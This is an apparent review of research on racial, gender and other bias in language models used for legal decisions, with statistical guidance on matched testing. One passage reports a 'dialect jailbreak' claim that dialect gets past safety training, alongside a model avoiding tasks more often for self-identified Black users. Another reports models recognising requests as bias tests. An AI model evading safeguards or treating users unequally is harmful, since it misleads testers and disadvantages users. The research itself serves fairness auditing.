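The ethnic differences on the legal questions were no more than a few hundredths. A shift of 0.04 would move a probability from 50% to 51%. These are averages, so larger changes on single questions can cancel out. In some of the five subject areas, the models answered Black and White users differently on more than half of the questions.

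The researchers also tried each legal question with different cities and kept the city that brought the model closest to an even split between yes and no. This makes bias easier to find, because a small influence changes the probabilities more when the decision is close. If identity shifts the log-odds by 0.2, a probability of 50% becomes 55%, but 95% becomes only 95.9%. The results therefore apply to close questions and probably overstate how much identity matters on ordinary ones. The chosen city could also differ between Llama 3 and Qwen3, which may account for some of their disagreement.

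The conversations are realistic but only loosely matched. People talked about different topics, and some may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the type of conversation, but not for its topic. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may be weak evidence of how the models treat Black Americans who ask about American law.

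### Courtroom experiments on dialect

The best-known work on dialect used models that are now long out of date. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to the same words in two dialects and judge the speaker. They showed language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person who wrote them. In one set, each of 2,019 tweets in African American English had a standard translation with the same meaning. In another, the tweets were unrelated, which gives less control but reflects how people who speak different dialects often talk about different things.

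The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* tested models on two hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. For an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. These figures combine results from models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The gap in convictions appeared in every type of model that could do the task, and the gap in death sentences appeared in every type but one.

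Courts don't decide murder cases from tweets, so the percentages don't estimate trial outcomes. The contrast between dialect and stated identity has held up better. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the traits the models most strongly associated with them were all positive. When given only a person's dialect, the same models associated the person with being suspicious, aggressive and rude. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing was not the cause.

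It is still hard to tell whether a model is responding to race or to low social status. To separate the two, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the usual pair. The two Nigerian varieties differ in prestige, while race stays roughly constant. In the experiment, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), ten open models were given 260 sets of sentences with matching meanings and judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. A legal tester could add a third or fourth dialect in the same way.

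### Stated and implied identity in newer models

Newer models can judge a person very differently depending on whether a name or dialect signals race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When only the name in a short biography changed, all 19 judged people with Black names more employable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When a personal introduction changed from standard English to African American English, all 19 judged the writer less employable, by an average of 30.5 points. Someone who tested only names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

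Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of discrimination that is easiest to test for, and have overcorrected. The dialect result rests on only 15 introductions, to which he systematically added features of African American English. Real writing may contain fewer of these features, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The result also concerns employability, which is not a legal outcome. But all 19 models rated messages in African American English as angrier, which could matter when a tool summarises a dispute or assesses an alleged threat.

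Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, compared stated and implied identity without changing anyone's name or dialect. They gave models 100 everyday moral dilemmas in which one option was better for the person described. The prompt either stated that person's race and gender or included a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out. Implying identity shifted models' choices against the person more often than stating it did, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Shifts in the person's favour increased by only 0.9 points.

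The puzzle makes the task harder, and a control experiment suggested that the added difficulty explained most of the effect in the smaller open models. In the most advanced models, the missing label seemed to be the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash treated people somewhat worse when the label was missing, while GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B treated them better. Real case files don't present a defendant's race as a puzzle, so testers may learn more from a variant in which Shafiei and colleagues used names. Most models shifted in the same direction in that variant too.

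Stating an identity can also widen the gap in how a model treats users. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences on politics, religion, race and gender. Gemma-3-12B refused users who introduced themselves as Black men 7.5 percentage points more often than users who introduced themselves as White men. The gap almost disappeared when the request was in African American English and had no introduction. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

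Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for the African American English results: Gemma was less helpful to users who introduced themselves as Black, and no more helpful with African American English than with standard English. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, Gemma avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times for users who said they were Black, 116 times for requests in African American English, and 95 times for requests in standard English with no introduction. Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, fits the idea of a jailbreak better, since Gemma avoided only 16 of those requests.

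The studies also measure different things. A stated label may make a model more cautious, which can help a defendant when the model recommends a sentence but frustrate a user who wants legal advice. In one example from Haq and Saldías, users who said they were Black got vague phrases such as "legal trouble" about a politician, while users who wrote in African American English learned that he had been convicted of corruption.

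### Matching the cue to the case file

Most testers can't run every cue on every case, so they should choose cues that fit the documents the tool will read. Someone without a lawyer who types a question into a chatbot reveals identity mainly through dialect, earlier conversations and perhaps a stored name. A law firm's drafting tool gets its instructions from a lawyer, usually in standard English. The client's identity appears in names and pronouns, and the client's dialect appears only in text messages, interviews and witness statements. Police and probation reports may state race and gender outright, so an explicit label is a realistic cue for a tool that reads them.

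The tester can decide which identity cues to change by reading a sample of real files, say 50, and noting every way each one reveals identity. If race mostly shows in quoted speech, a test that changes only names will miss most of the risk. A names-only test is also useless for a tool that deletes names before the model reads the file, because the tool would pass automatically.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one, since opposite effects would cancel out in an average. A stated label is easy to add because only one word changes, but a good result with a label doesn't show that the model will treat people fairly when their identity is only implied.

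The more realistic a cue is, the harder it is to say what caused a difference. That may not matter much to someone deciding whether to buy a tool, since a client whose messages the model reads less favorably suffers the same harm whether it reacted to race, class or grammar. But someone who has to prove or correct racial discrimination needs extra versions of the text to separate the causes, such as one in standard English at the same reading level or one in a second dialect of equally low status.

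## Telling bias apart from random variation and test design

When a model recommends probation for a man and prison for a woman on the same facts, gender is only one possible cause. The model might also give different answers to the same prompt. And anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a few large differences by chance.

To separate these causes, the tester first measures the re-run baseline by running each version of each case several times. The tester then compares the rate of changed answers in the matched pairs with that baseline and calculates a margin of error. If the test covers several models, groups or outcomes, the tester also has to correct for the number of comparisons. The results should state the smallest effect the test could have found, because a test that is too small will usually make even a biased model look fair.

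### How often the same prompt gives a different answer

The most detailed measurements of re-run baselines come from medicine. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model 16 invented patient cases ten times each, with identical wording, and had it make six yes-or-no decisions about each patient. Two runs of the same case gave different answers to the same decision in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor developer predicted it. Anyone testing a legal tool therefore has to measure the baseline on that tool.

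The baseline also depends on the question. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. "Does this defendant deserve leniency?" is similarly vague and would probably have a high baseline too. An average over several questions would hide these differences, so each type of answer needs its own baseline.

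Most of the variation came from a minority of decisions. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. Close legal questions make bias easier to find (see the previous section), but they also raise the baseline of random variation.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always eliminate random variation. It did so in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, but the outputs of a model hosted by an outside company still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons. Hosting services process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the model's calculations. If the tool normally runs at a higher temperature, the tester should use that setting, because a temperature of zero exaggerates slight preferences.

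### A three-point difference in 200 pairs

Suppose a model has to recommend prison or probation in 200 matched pairs, and its answer changes in 28 of them, or 14%. When the tester runs 200 unchanged prompts twice, the answer changes in 22, or 11%. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1)(1 − p(1))/n + p(2)(1 − p(2))/n].

With p(1) = 0.14, p(2) = 0.11 and n = 200, the square root, called the standard error, is about 3.3 percentage points, and the margin is about 6.5. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −3.5 and 9.5 points, so the three-point excess shows nothing. (The formula treats the matched pairs and the re-runs as separate samples. If both use the same cases, a paired calculation may give a somewhat narrower margin.)

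Researchers often call a test large enough if it would detect a real effect 80% of the time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, calculate the smallest effect that meets this standard as 2.80 times the standard error. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. In the example, the smallest detectable difference is 9.3 points. To detect a difference of three points, the tester would need

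n = (2.80 / 0.03)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 1,900

observations per condition, that is, 1,900 matched pairs and 1,900 plain re-runs. These should come from different cases as far as possible. Running the same 200 cases ten times gives 2,000 answers but only 200 sets of facts, and the answers about any one case tend to go together.

### The direction of the changes

The test needs so many observations because the rate of changed answers barely responds to bias. For a yes-or-no decision, let p(A) and p(B) be the probabilities that the model recommends prison for the two versions of a case. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

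expected rate of changed answers = ½[f(A) + f(B)] + (p(B) − p(A))²,

where f(A) = 2p(A)(1 − p(A)) is the re-run baseline for version A, and f(B) is the same for version B. Identity adds only the last term, which is squared, so a shift of ten percentage points in the probability of prison adds just one point to the rate of changed answers. Conversely, a true excess of three points would mean that identity typically shifted the probability by about 17 points. A rate of changed answers close to the baseline is therefore no evidence that a model is fair.

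Measuring the baseline for only one version can make the results more misleading. If the model recommends prison 60% of the time for the man and 70% for the woman, its answer changes in 48% of re-runs for him and 42% for her. The answers differ in 46% of matched pairs. A tester who re-ran only the man's version would compare 46% with 48% and conclude that changing the defendant's gender made the model more stable, even though the model recommends prison ten percentage points more often for the woman.

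Counting the direction of the changes makes better use of the data. If gender has no effect, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly between those harsher on the woman and those harsher on the man. Of the 28 changed pairs in the example, a split of 16 to 12 would be weak evidence of bias, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Chance produces a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation, called the exact McNemar test, needs only one run of each version. The same 200 pairs could therefore provide good evidence of directional bias even though the three-point excess provides none.

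The McNemar test, like the average difference D, can miss effects that cancel out, such as harsher treatment of women in assault cases and of men in theft cases. Detecting such effects requires either a separate test for each type of case, planned in advance, or many runs of both versions of each case.

### Ninety-six tests and five false alarms

Most testers make more than one comparison. Testing four models on eight personal attributes and three outcomes takes 96 tests. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if identity had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Even if none of the models had any bias, about five of the tests (96 × 0.05 = 4.8) would come out significant on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

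The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. With 96 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95 and so on, and calls results significant until it reaches a p-value that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/96, and calls the results with the k smallest p-values significant.

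Suppose the three smallest of the 96 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0014, and all the others are above 0.05. Under the Holm correction, only 0.0004 is significant, because 0.0009 is larger than 0.05/95, or about 0.0005. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three are significant, because 0.0014 is smaller than 0.05 × 3/96, or about 0.0016. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a tester choosing which results to follow up, while Holm is safer for someone who plans to accuse a particular product of discrimination.

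Correction also makes each test less sensitive. If the earlier example's test of 200 pairs were one of 96 and had to pass the strictest Holm threshold, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 9.3 to about 14 points. The tester should report the higher figure.

Some researchers instead ask whether the number of significant results is higher than chance would produce. If 12 of the 96 tests are significant, a binomial test gives the probability of getting 12 or more when each has a 5% chance:

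P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(96, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(96 − k), for k from 12 to 96.

The formula gives about 0.3%, but it assumes that the tests are independent. If they were, this would be strong evidence of bias somewhere, even if no single result survived correction. In a matched test they seldom are, because the same cases appear in many of the tests and several groups are often compared with the same reference group. In an extreme example, the 96 tests might fall into eight sets of 12, with all the tests in a set always giving the same result. A single false alarm would then produce 12 significant results, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

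Young and Matthews compared answers about each of seven patient groups with the same set of answers about White men. If one of the answers about White men happens to be unusual, all seven differences shift together. They found 25 p-values below 0.05 among 1,386 comparisons, but did not compare that count with the number expected by chance because the comparisons were linked in this way. A tester who wants to use the count can shuffle the identity labels within each case many times, repeat all the tests after each shuffle, and see how often the shuffled data give at least as many significant results. Shuffling within cases preserves the links between the tests.

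### A pain-treatment study as a model of method

The study by Young and Matthews is about medicine, but legal testers could copy much of its method. It covers 17 models, some at more than one setting, for 24 configurations in total. The models read cases about patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids. The patients differed only in race and sex, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name.

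Each comparison used the same case and, where the provider allowed it, the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws. Using the same seed can remove some random variation, but it gave no benefit in half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort.

Seeds can also distort the comparison with the baseline. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B, a small model, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of re-runs with different seeds. The decision changed in only 5.7% of pairs that differed in the patient's identity but shared a seed, and in 19.3% of pairs that differed in both. The matched pairs and the re-runs have to treat seeds in the same way, or the baseline will be far too high.

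Young and Matthews also used several names per group. In one set of results, Gemma 3 appeared to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other groups scored an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they could have reported a bias against White men. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so this explanation is tentative.

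None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant when the correction was applied only within single models, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered opioids more often. Because a lack of significant results doesn't prove equality, Young and Matthews also calculated the largest differences consistent with the data. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings and about 16 percentage points in opioid offers, so a serious disparity in opioid offers remains possible.

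Differences between models were much larger. For White male patients in the same 50 cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%. Results also differed between copies of the same model. A copy of Gemma 3 served by an outside company recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on a local computer. A law firm that changes the model, the host or the reasoning setting should therefore repeat the bias test.

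In an early version of the study, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. This copying would have made the models appear unbiased. A prosecutor's proposed sentence in a legal file could have the same effect, so the tester should check whether the model is copying it. The study's hypotheses were not registered in advance, and the models could give only short answers in a fixed format.

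### The order of the evidence

Prompt layout alone can change a legal judgment. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, the model also had to give a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials. The results for people come from an earlier experiment with Polish lawyers, judges and members of the public.

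| Who rated the defendant | Ratings requested | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o | Intermediate and final | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | Intermediate and final | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| People | Intermediate and final | 4.00 | 5.77 |

GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 both gave higher average final ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, since a lower temperature produced almost the same pattern. Asking for an intermediate rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came last. Three alternative sets of instructions, including one that told the model to reason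 carefully, did not remove the order effect.

Reversing the evidence also changes how far each passage is from the end of the prompt, so the experiment can't show exactly what changed the ratings. The cases were also much shorter than real files. Still, GPT-4o's average rating rose by more than a point even though no fact about the defendant changed. Both versions in a matched test therefore need to present the evidence in the same order, and the tester should repeat the test with the order reversed. If the tool scores a file in stages, the test needs to do the same.

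### Wording, ranking and planted bias

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the effects of changing a person's identity with the effects of changing how a case was presented. They gave 11 models invented cases from ten fields and changed the person's name or race, the prestige of a source, or the wording of a fact. On average, the answer changed in 2.2% of pairs when identity changed, 5.8% when prestige changed and 5.0% when wording changed. Investment advice, where both figures exceeded 20%, raised the last two averages considerably. In criminal cases, identity changed 3.7% of answers, more than prestige (2.8%) or wording (1.8%), but each of these percentages represents four answers or fewer out of about 110, so chance could easily explain the order. In questions about the merits of legal claims, identity changed 0.9% of answers.

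Despite the title of Basu and Chakraborty's paper, identity changed only 2.2% of answers, which is within the paper's noise baseline of about 5%. They estimated that baseline by changing punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym. It was probably too high, because by the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues, the expected rate of changed answers in matched pairs can't be lower than the average rate when each version is simply re-run. Even a synonym may have some effect of its own, so trivial rewordings are a useful extra check but can't replace plain re-runs.

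Basu and Chakraborty also built cases from real records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 7.5% of the 200 pairs that differed in name or race, with a margin of error from 4.6% to 12.0%. They take this as a sign that invented cases understate bias, but they compare one model with the average of 11.

The format of the question could also matter. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models and applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple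 comparisons. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study. In lending and triage, the smallest effect they could detect was two to three times larger than that penalty, so the question remains open there.

Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by an average of 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender on a standardised scale, although the margin of error was too wide to be sure which was larger. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also reports that most models tended to prefer the first candidate listed. If a custody tool reads statements from both parents, the tester should put the mother's first in half the runs and the father's in the other half.

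Recent models often treat a request as a likely test. Vohra and Ravikiran measured this for fairness tests in hiring, lending and triage, but not in law. When asked what a request was for, the models described 89% of requests to rank identical applications as bias tests, but none of the requests to rate a single application.

Vohra and Ravikiran also came close to reporting a bias that didn't exist. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, because the schedule that assigned names to applications had given the Black names weaker applications on average. When they compared the same applications, the effect was only 0.01 points. A legal test can go wrong in the same way if the tester runs only some of the matched versions, or if more answers are missing for one group than for another.

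Researchers studying triage rankings checked the sensitivity of their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Someone testing a legal prediction model can do the same by, for example, adding two months to every prison sentence predicted for women in a copy of the results. If the analysis doesn't detect the extra two months, it would probably miss a real bias of that size too.

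## Testing predictions of sentences, verdicts and custody

In matched tests of sentencing, verdicts and custody, changing a person's identity often changes the model's answer. The changes are usually small, and models that react to the same attribute often favour different groups. Studies that compare models with judges tend to report more favourable results for the models, mainly because models vary less than judges do.

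### Sentences in Chinese criminal cases

JudiFair is the largest of these tests. Hu and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese judgments and defined 65 attributes of the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge and the procedure. These attributes have 161 possible values, which makes 177,100 versions of the case facts. A sentence such as "Defendant is female" sets each value, and the prompt instructs the model to follow that sentence if anything else in the file contradicts it. The results therefore apply to attributes that are stated outright, and may not hold for those implied by names or dialect.

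Of the 15 models run at temperature zero, 14 showed a larger number of significant effects on sentence length than chance would explain. For the median model, 26 of the 65 attributes had a significant effect. Hu and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, a lenient threshold at which chance alone would produce about ten false positives in each model's 96 comparisons. Their binomial test also treats linked comparisons as independent. Chance is still a poor explanation, because at least eight p-values for GLM-4, a Chinese model, were below 0.0005, low enough to pass the Holm correction for 96 tests.

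The direction of the bias is less certain. According to the paper's text, models that react to gender generally treat women more leniently, as human courts do, but the detailed results show the opposite for most models. The table below covers 12 of the models and counts effects with p-values below 0.1.

| Change to the defendant | Models that gave longer sentences | Models that gave shorter sentences |
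|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 6 (by 4–11%) | 3 (by 3–4%) |
| Ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | 2 (by 2–4%) | 6 (by 6–13%) |
| No savings instead of a million yuan | 1 (by 8%) | 8 (by 2–12%) |
| Gay or bisexual instead of heterosexual | 4 (by 1–5%) | 2 (by 1–3%) |
| Registered in another province instead of locally | 2 (by 1%) | 2 (by 2%) |

JudiFair's results for gender and ethnicity look suspicious, because the six models that gave women longer sentences are the same six that gave ethnic minorities shorter ones. If someone accidentally swapped the groups for those six models, correcting this would make all nine models in the gender results lenient to women and all eight in the ethnicity results harsh on minorities. That would match the paper's statement that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. Only a new analysis of the data could show whether the text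 or the tables are wrong. Until then, JudiFair is good evidence that a defendant's gender affects these models, but not of which gender they favour.

Hu and colleagues also write that models tend to punish defendants with rural household registration, an official status that ties Chinese citizens to a home area. But their test compared local defendants with defendants from another province, who may well come from a city, and the effects were tiny and went in both directions.

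The defendant's savings had a more consistent effect, with eight of nine models giving poorer defendants shorter sentences. A judge in a theft case might have a reason to do the same, since stealing out of need is arguably less blameworthy than stealing with a million yuan in savings.

Some of the bias probably comes from patterns in real judgments. In JudiFair, at least ten models gave longer sentences for the same crime when the prompt said that a high court, rather than a primary court, was hearing the case. Serious crimes usually go to higher courts, so a model can learn to associate those courts with long sentences.

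Hu and colleagues give two figures for inconsistency in their text, "over 15%" and "around 18%", but their published table gives an average of 20.6% and a median of 17.3%. Without two models that are both above 55%, the average is 15.0%. They report no baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is re-run, though they ran some prompts three times while checking the wording. At temperature 1, average inconsistency was about 67%, and much of that must be random variation. The inconsistency figures therefore can't show how much identity matters. The effects on sentence length are better evidence, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

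The predictions were also far from the real sentences. The average error was 65 months, ranging from 46 months for a DeepSeek model to 111 for LFM 40B. As a percentage of the real sentence, the error averaged 219%. A prediction that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%, so the models must often have predicted sentences several times too long.

Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models were more biased, and suggest that models learn bias along with the patterns that make them accurate. This finding depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B. Across all 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of attributes with a significant effect is about −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which could easily arise by chance among 14 models. LFM 40B may look less biased than the others only because it gave the most erratic answers, which makes any bias harder to detect.

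### Sexual orientation and silent explanations

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether a defendant's sexual orientation changes the sentence a model recommends. Six models gave 3,236 valid answers and, on average, recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in scenarios where the context made sexual orientation prominent. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

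None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so only a comparison of the sentences revealed the gap. A model's explanation is also generated text, and it may leave out factors that affected the result.

Some of the gap may be legitimate if orientation was legally relevant in the scenarios, for example if the defendant hit a man who had shouted a homophobic insult at him. A gap in an ordinary burglary case would be much harder to defend.

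### Custody after a Czech divorce

Parents may ask a chatbot what a court is likely to decide before they speak to a lawyer. For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four models how to divide the children's time. They called the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. They gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent, and ran each combination 20 times. Of the 2,880 runs, 2,494 produced a usable answer.

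Comparing Adam with Eve is not a matched test, because the two parents differ in more than gender. Eve took the parental leave and earns less, and the case introduces Adam first. Parent2 has the same history as Eve, so the neutral version shows how much of the gap comes from these other differences. The remainder is an estimate of the effect of the names:

effect of names = (Eve − Adam) − (Parent2 − Parent1).

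The table shows the average share of the children's time that each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 0 points |

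Three of the models favoured the mother. Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral baseline, but Llama 3.3 gave her slightly less than Parent2.

Claude Haiku's large effect may be partly a recording error. When Eve was violent towards her partner, Haiku gave her an average of 68% of the children's time, but it gave Parent2 only 30% for the same violence. When Eve tightly controlled the children's social contacts, she got 60%, while Parent2 got 38%. In both cases, Eve's share is close to what the other parent received in the neutral version. Haiku may have been extremely biased, or some of the ratios may have been recorded the wrong way round, so that a 30% share for Eve became 70%.

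The answers about physical harm to the children support the same conclusion. Eve's average share was 67%, against 3% for Parent2, and her results had a standard deviation of 34 points, which suggests a mixture of very high and very low answers. This is hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the raw text of successful runs. Without these three problems, the effect of the names in Haiku falls from 15 points to about 2. A tester can avoid this doubt by asking for each parent's share by name and saving every answer in full.

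Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance. All the runs also concern a single family, so they are weak evidence about other divorces. A stronger test would use many families and run two versions of each case, with the mother's and father's histories swapped in the second.

A preference for mothers would match Czech court practice. The law treats both parents alike, but mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model trained on older cases could therefore overestimate a mother's chances even when asked only to predict the court's decision.

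### Models as jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-juror experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. The models read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. Versions of the transcript varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged all 24 combinations 32 times, for a total of 2,304 verdicts.

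The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black defendants, with a margin of error from 1.29 to 1.93. If a Black defendant had a 20% chance of conviction, a White defendant in the same case would have about a 28% chance. Having five accusers instead of one had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by 18. Claude gave almost no guilty verdicts, so the difference between Black and White defendants comes mainly from the two OpenAI models.

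The paper also reports that the models gave White defendants higher guilt ratings. However, the test statistic for race is identical to the one for reporting delay, probably because of a copying error, so the verdicts are more reliable evidence than the ratings.

Sun and colleagues also looked for overcorrection, which here would mean treating White defendants more harshly to avoid seeming racist. Before each verdict, the model answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how worried it was about appearing racist towards minorities. Its worry scores were higher when the defendant was Black, but they hardly correlated with its guilt ratings (−0.08). The worry scores explained part of the racial difference in one statistical analysis and none in another.

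Stereotypes about the crime explained the difference more consistently. The models rated White defendants as more typical sex offenders and as less credible, and both ratings explained part of the difference. But a model's answers about its own worry or beliefs are also generated text, and may not reveal what produced the verdict. The questions probably didn't create the bias, since a pilot study without them also found harsher treatment of White defendants.

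In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 newer models on JuryBench, a set of 500 invented and deliberately controversial US criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two alternative defendants with different backgrounds and 12 jurors whose politics range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The models played each juror with and without a statement from the defendant. Wu scored the verdicts from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the most serious crime.

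Nearly all the models gave more lenient verdicts when the defendant's background was likely to appeal to someone with the simulated juror's politics. Simulated conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. The defendant's statement left the verdict unchanged in roughly 70% to 85% of decisions, depending on the model, but it made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission of guilt.

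These results don't show what the models would decide without an assigned character. One prompt describes the juror as a 28-year-old White woman who attended Black Lives Matter protests, so the model may return a lenient verdict only because it is playing that character. GPT-5.4 also wrote the backgrounds and scored which political views each defendant would appeal to, although an expert checked the scores. The two defendants in a case have different life stories and make different statements, so JuryBench can't isolate the effect of race, gender or any other single attribute. A lawyer who rehearses a case with simulated jurors also needs evidence that real jurors differ as much as the simulated ones do.

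### The case for models over judges

The best argument for using models is that human judges disagree a great deal about the same case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave under three kinds of prompt. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and all the models came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The paper uses that average as a rough substitute for the correct sentence, which nobody knows.

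Other evidence supports this result. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found that the sentences models predicted correlated strongly with those courts had imposed. The predicted sentences were about as severe as the real ones and were consistent between runs and between models. The models performed much better than those in JudiFair, although the cases and models differed. In the mock-jury experiment, the models' ratings of guilt had standard deviations of 3 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 to 32 for people.

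Defendants have good reason to care about this. If a sentence depends on which judge is available, two people who did the same thing can serve terms that are years apart. The usual way to combine such random variation with bias is

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right sentence for a woman is 60 months. Judges give her 60 months on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A model gives her 66 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 0² + 20² = 400 for the judges and 6² + 2² = 40 for the model. Although the model is biased against her, its sentence will usually be closer to the right one than a randomly chosen judge's.

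### Low variation and directional bias

Now suppose that the same model gives a man 60 months for the same crime, as the judges do. The model varies less than the judges and stays closer to their average, but it gives women six extra months in almost every case, while the judges have no gender bias. The model would do better than the judges in a study of variation and distance from the average, and the study would not reveal its bias, because researchers can measure both without changing the defendant's identity.

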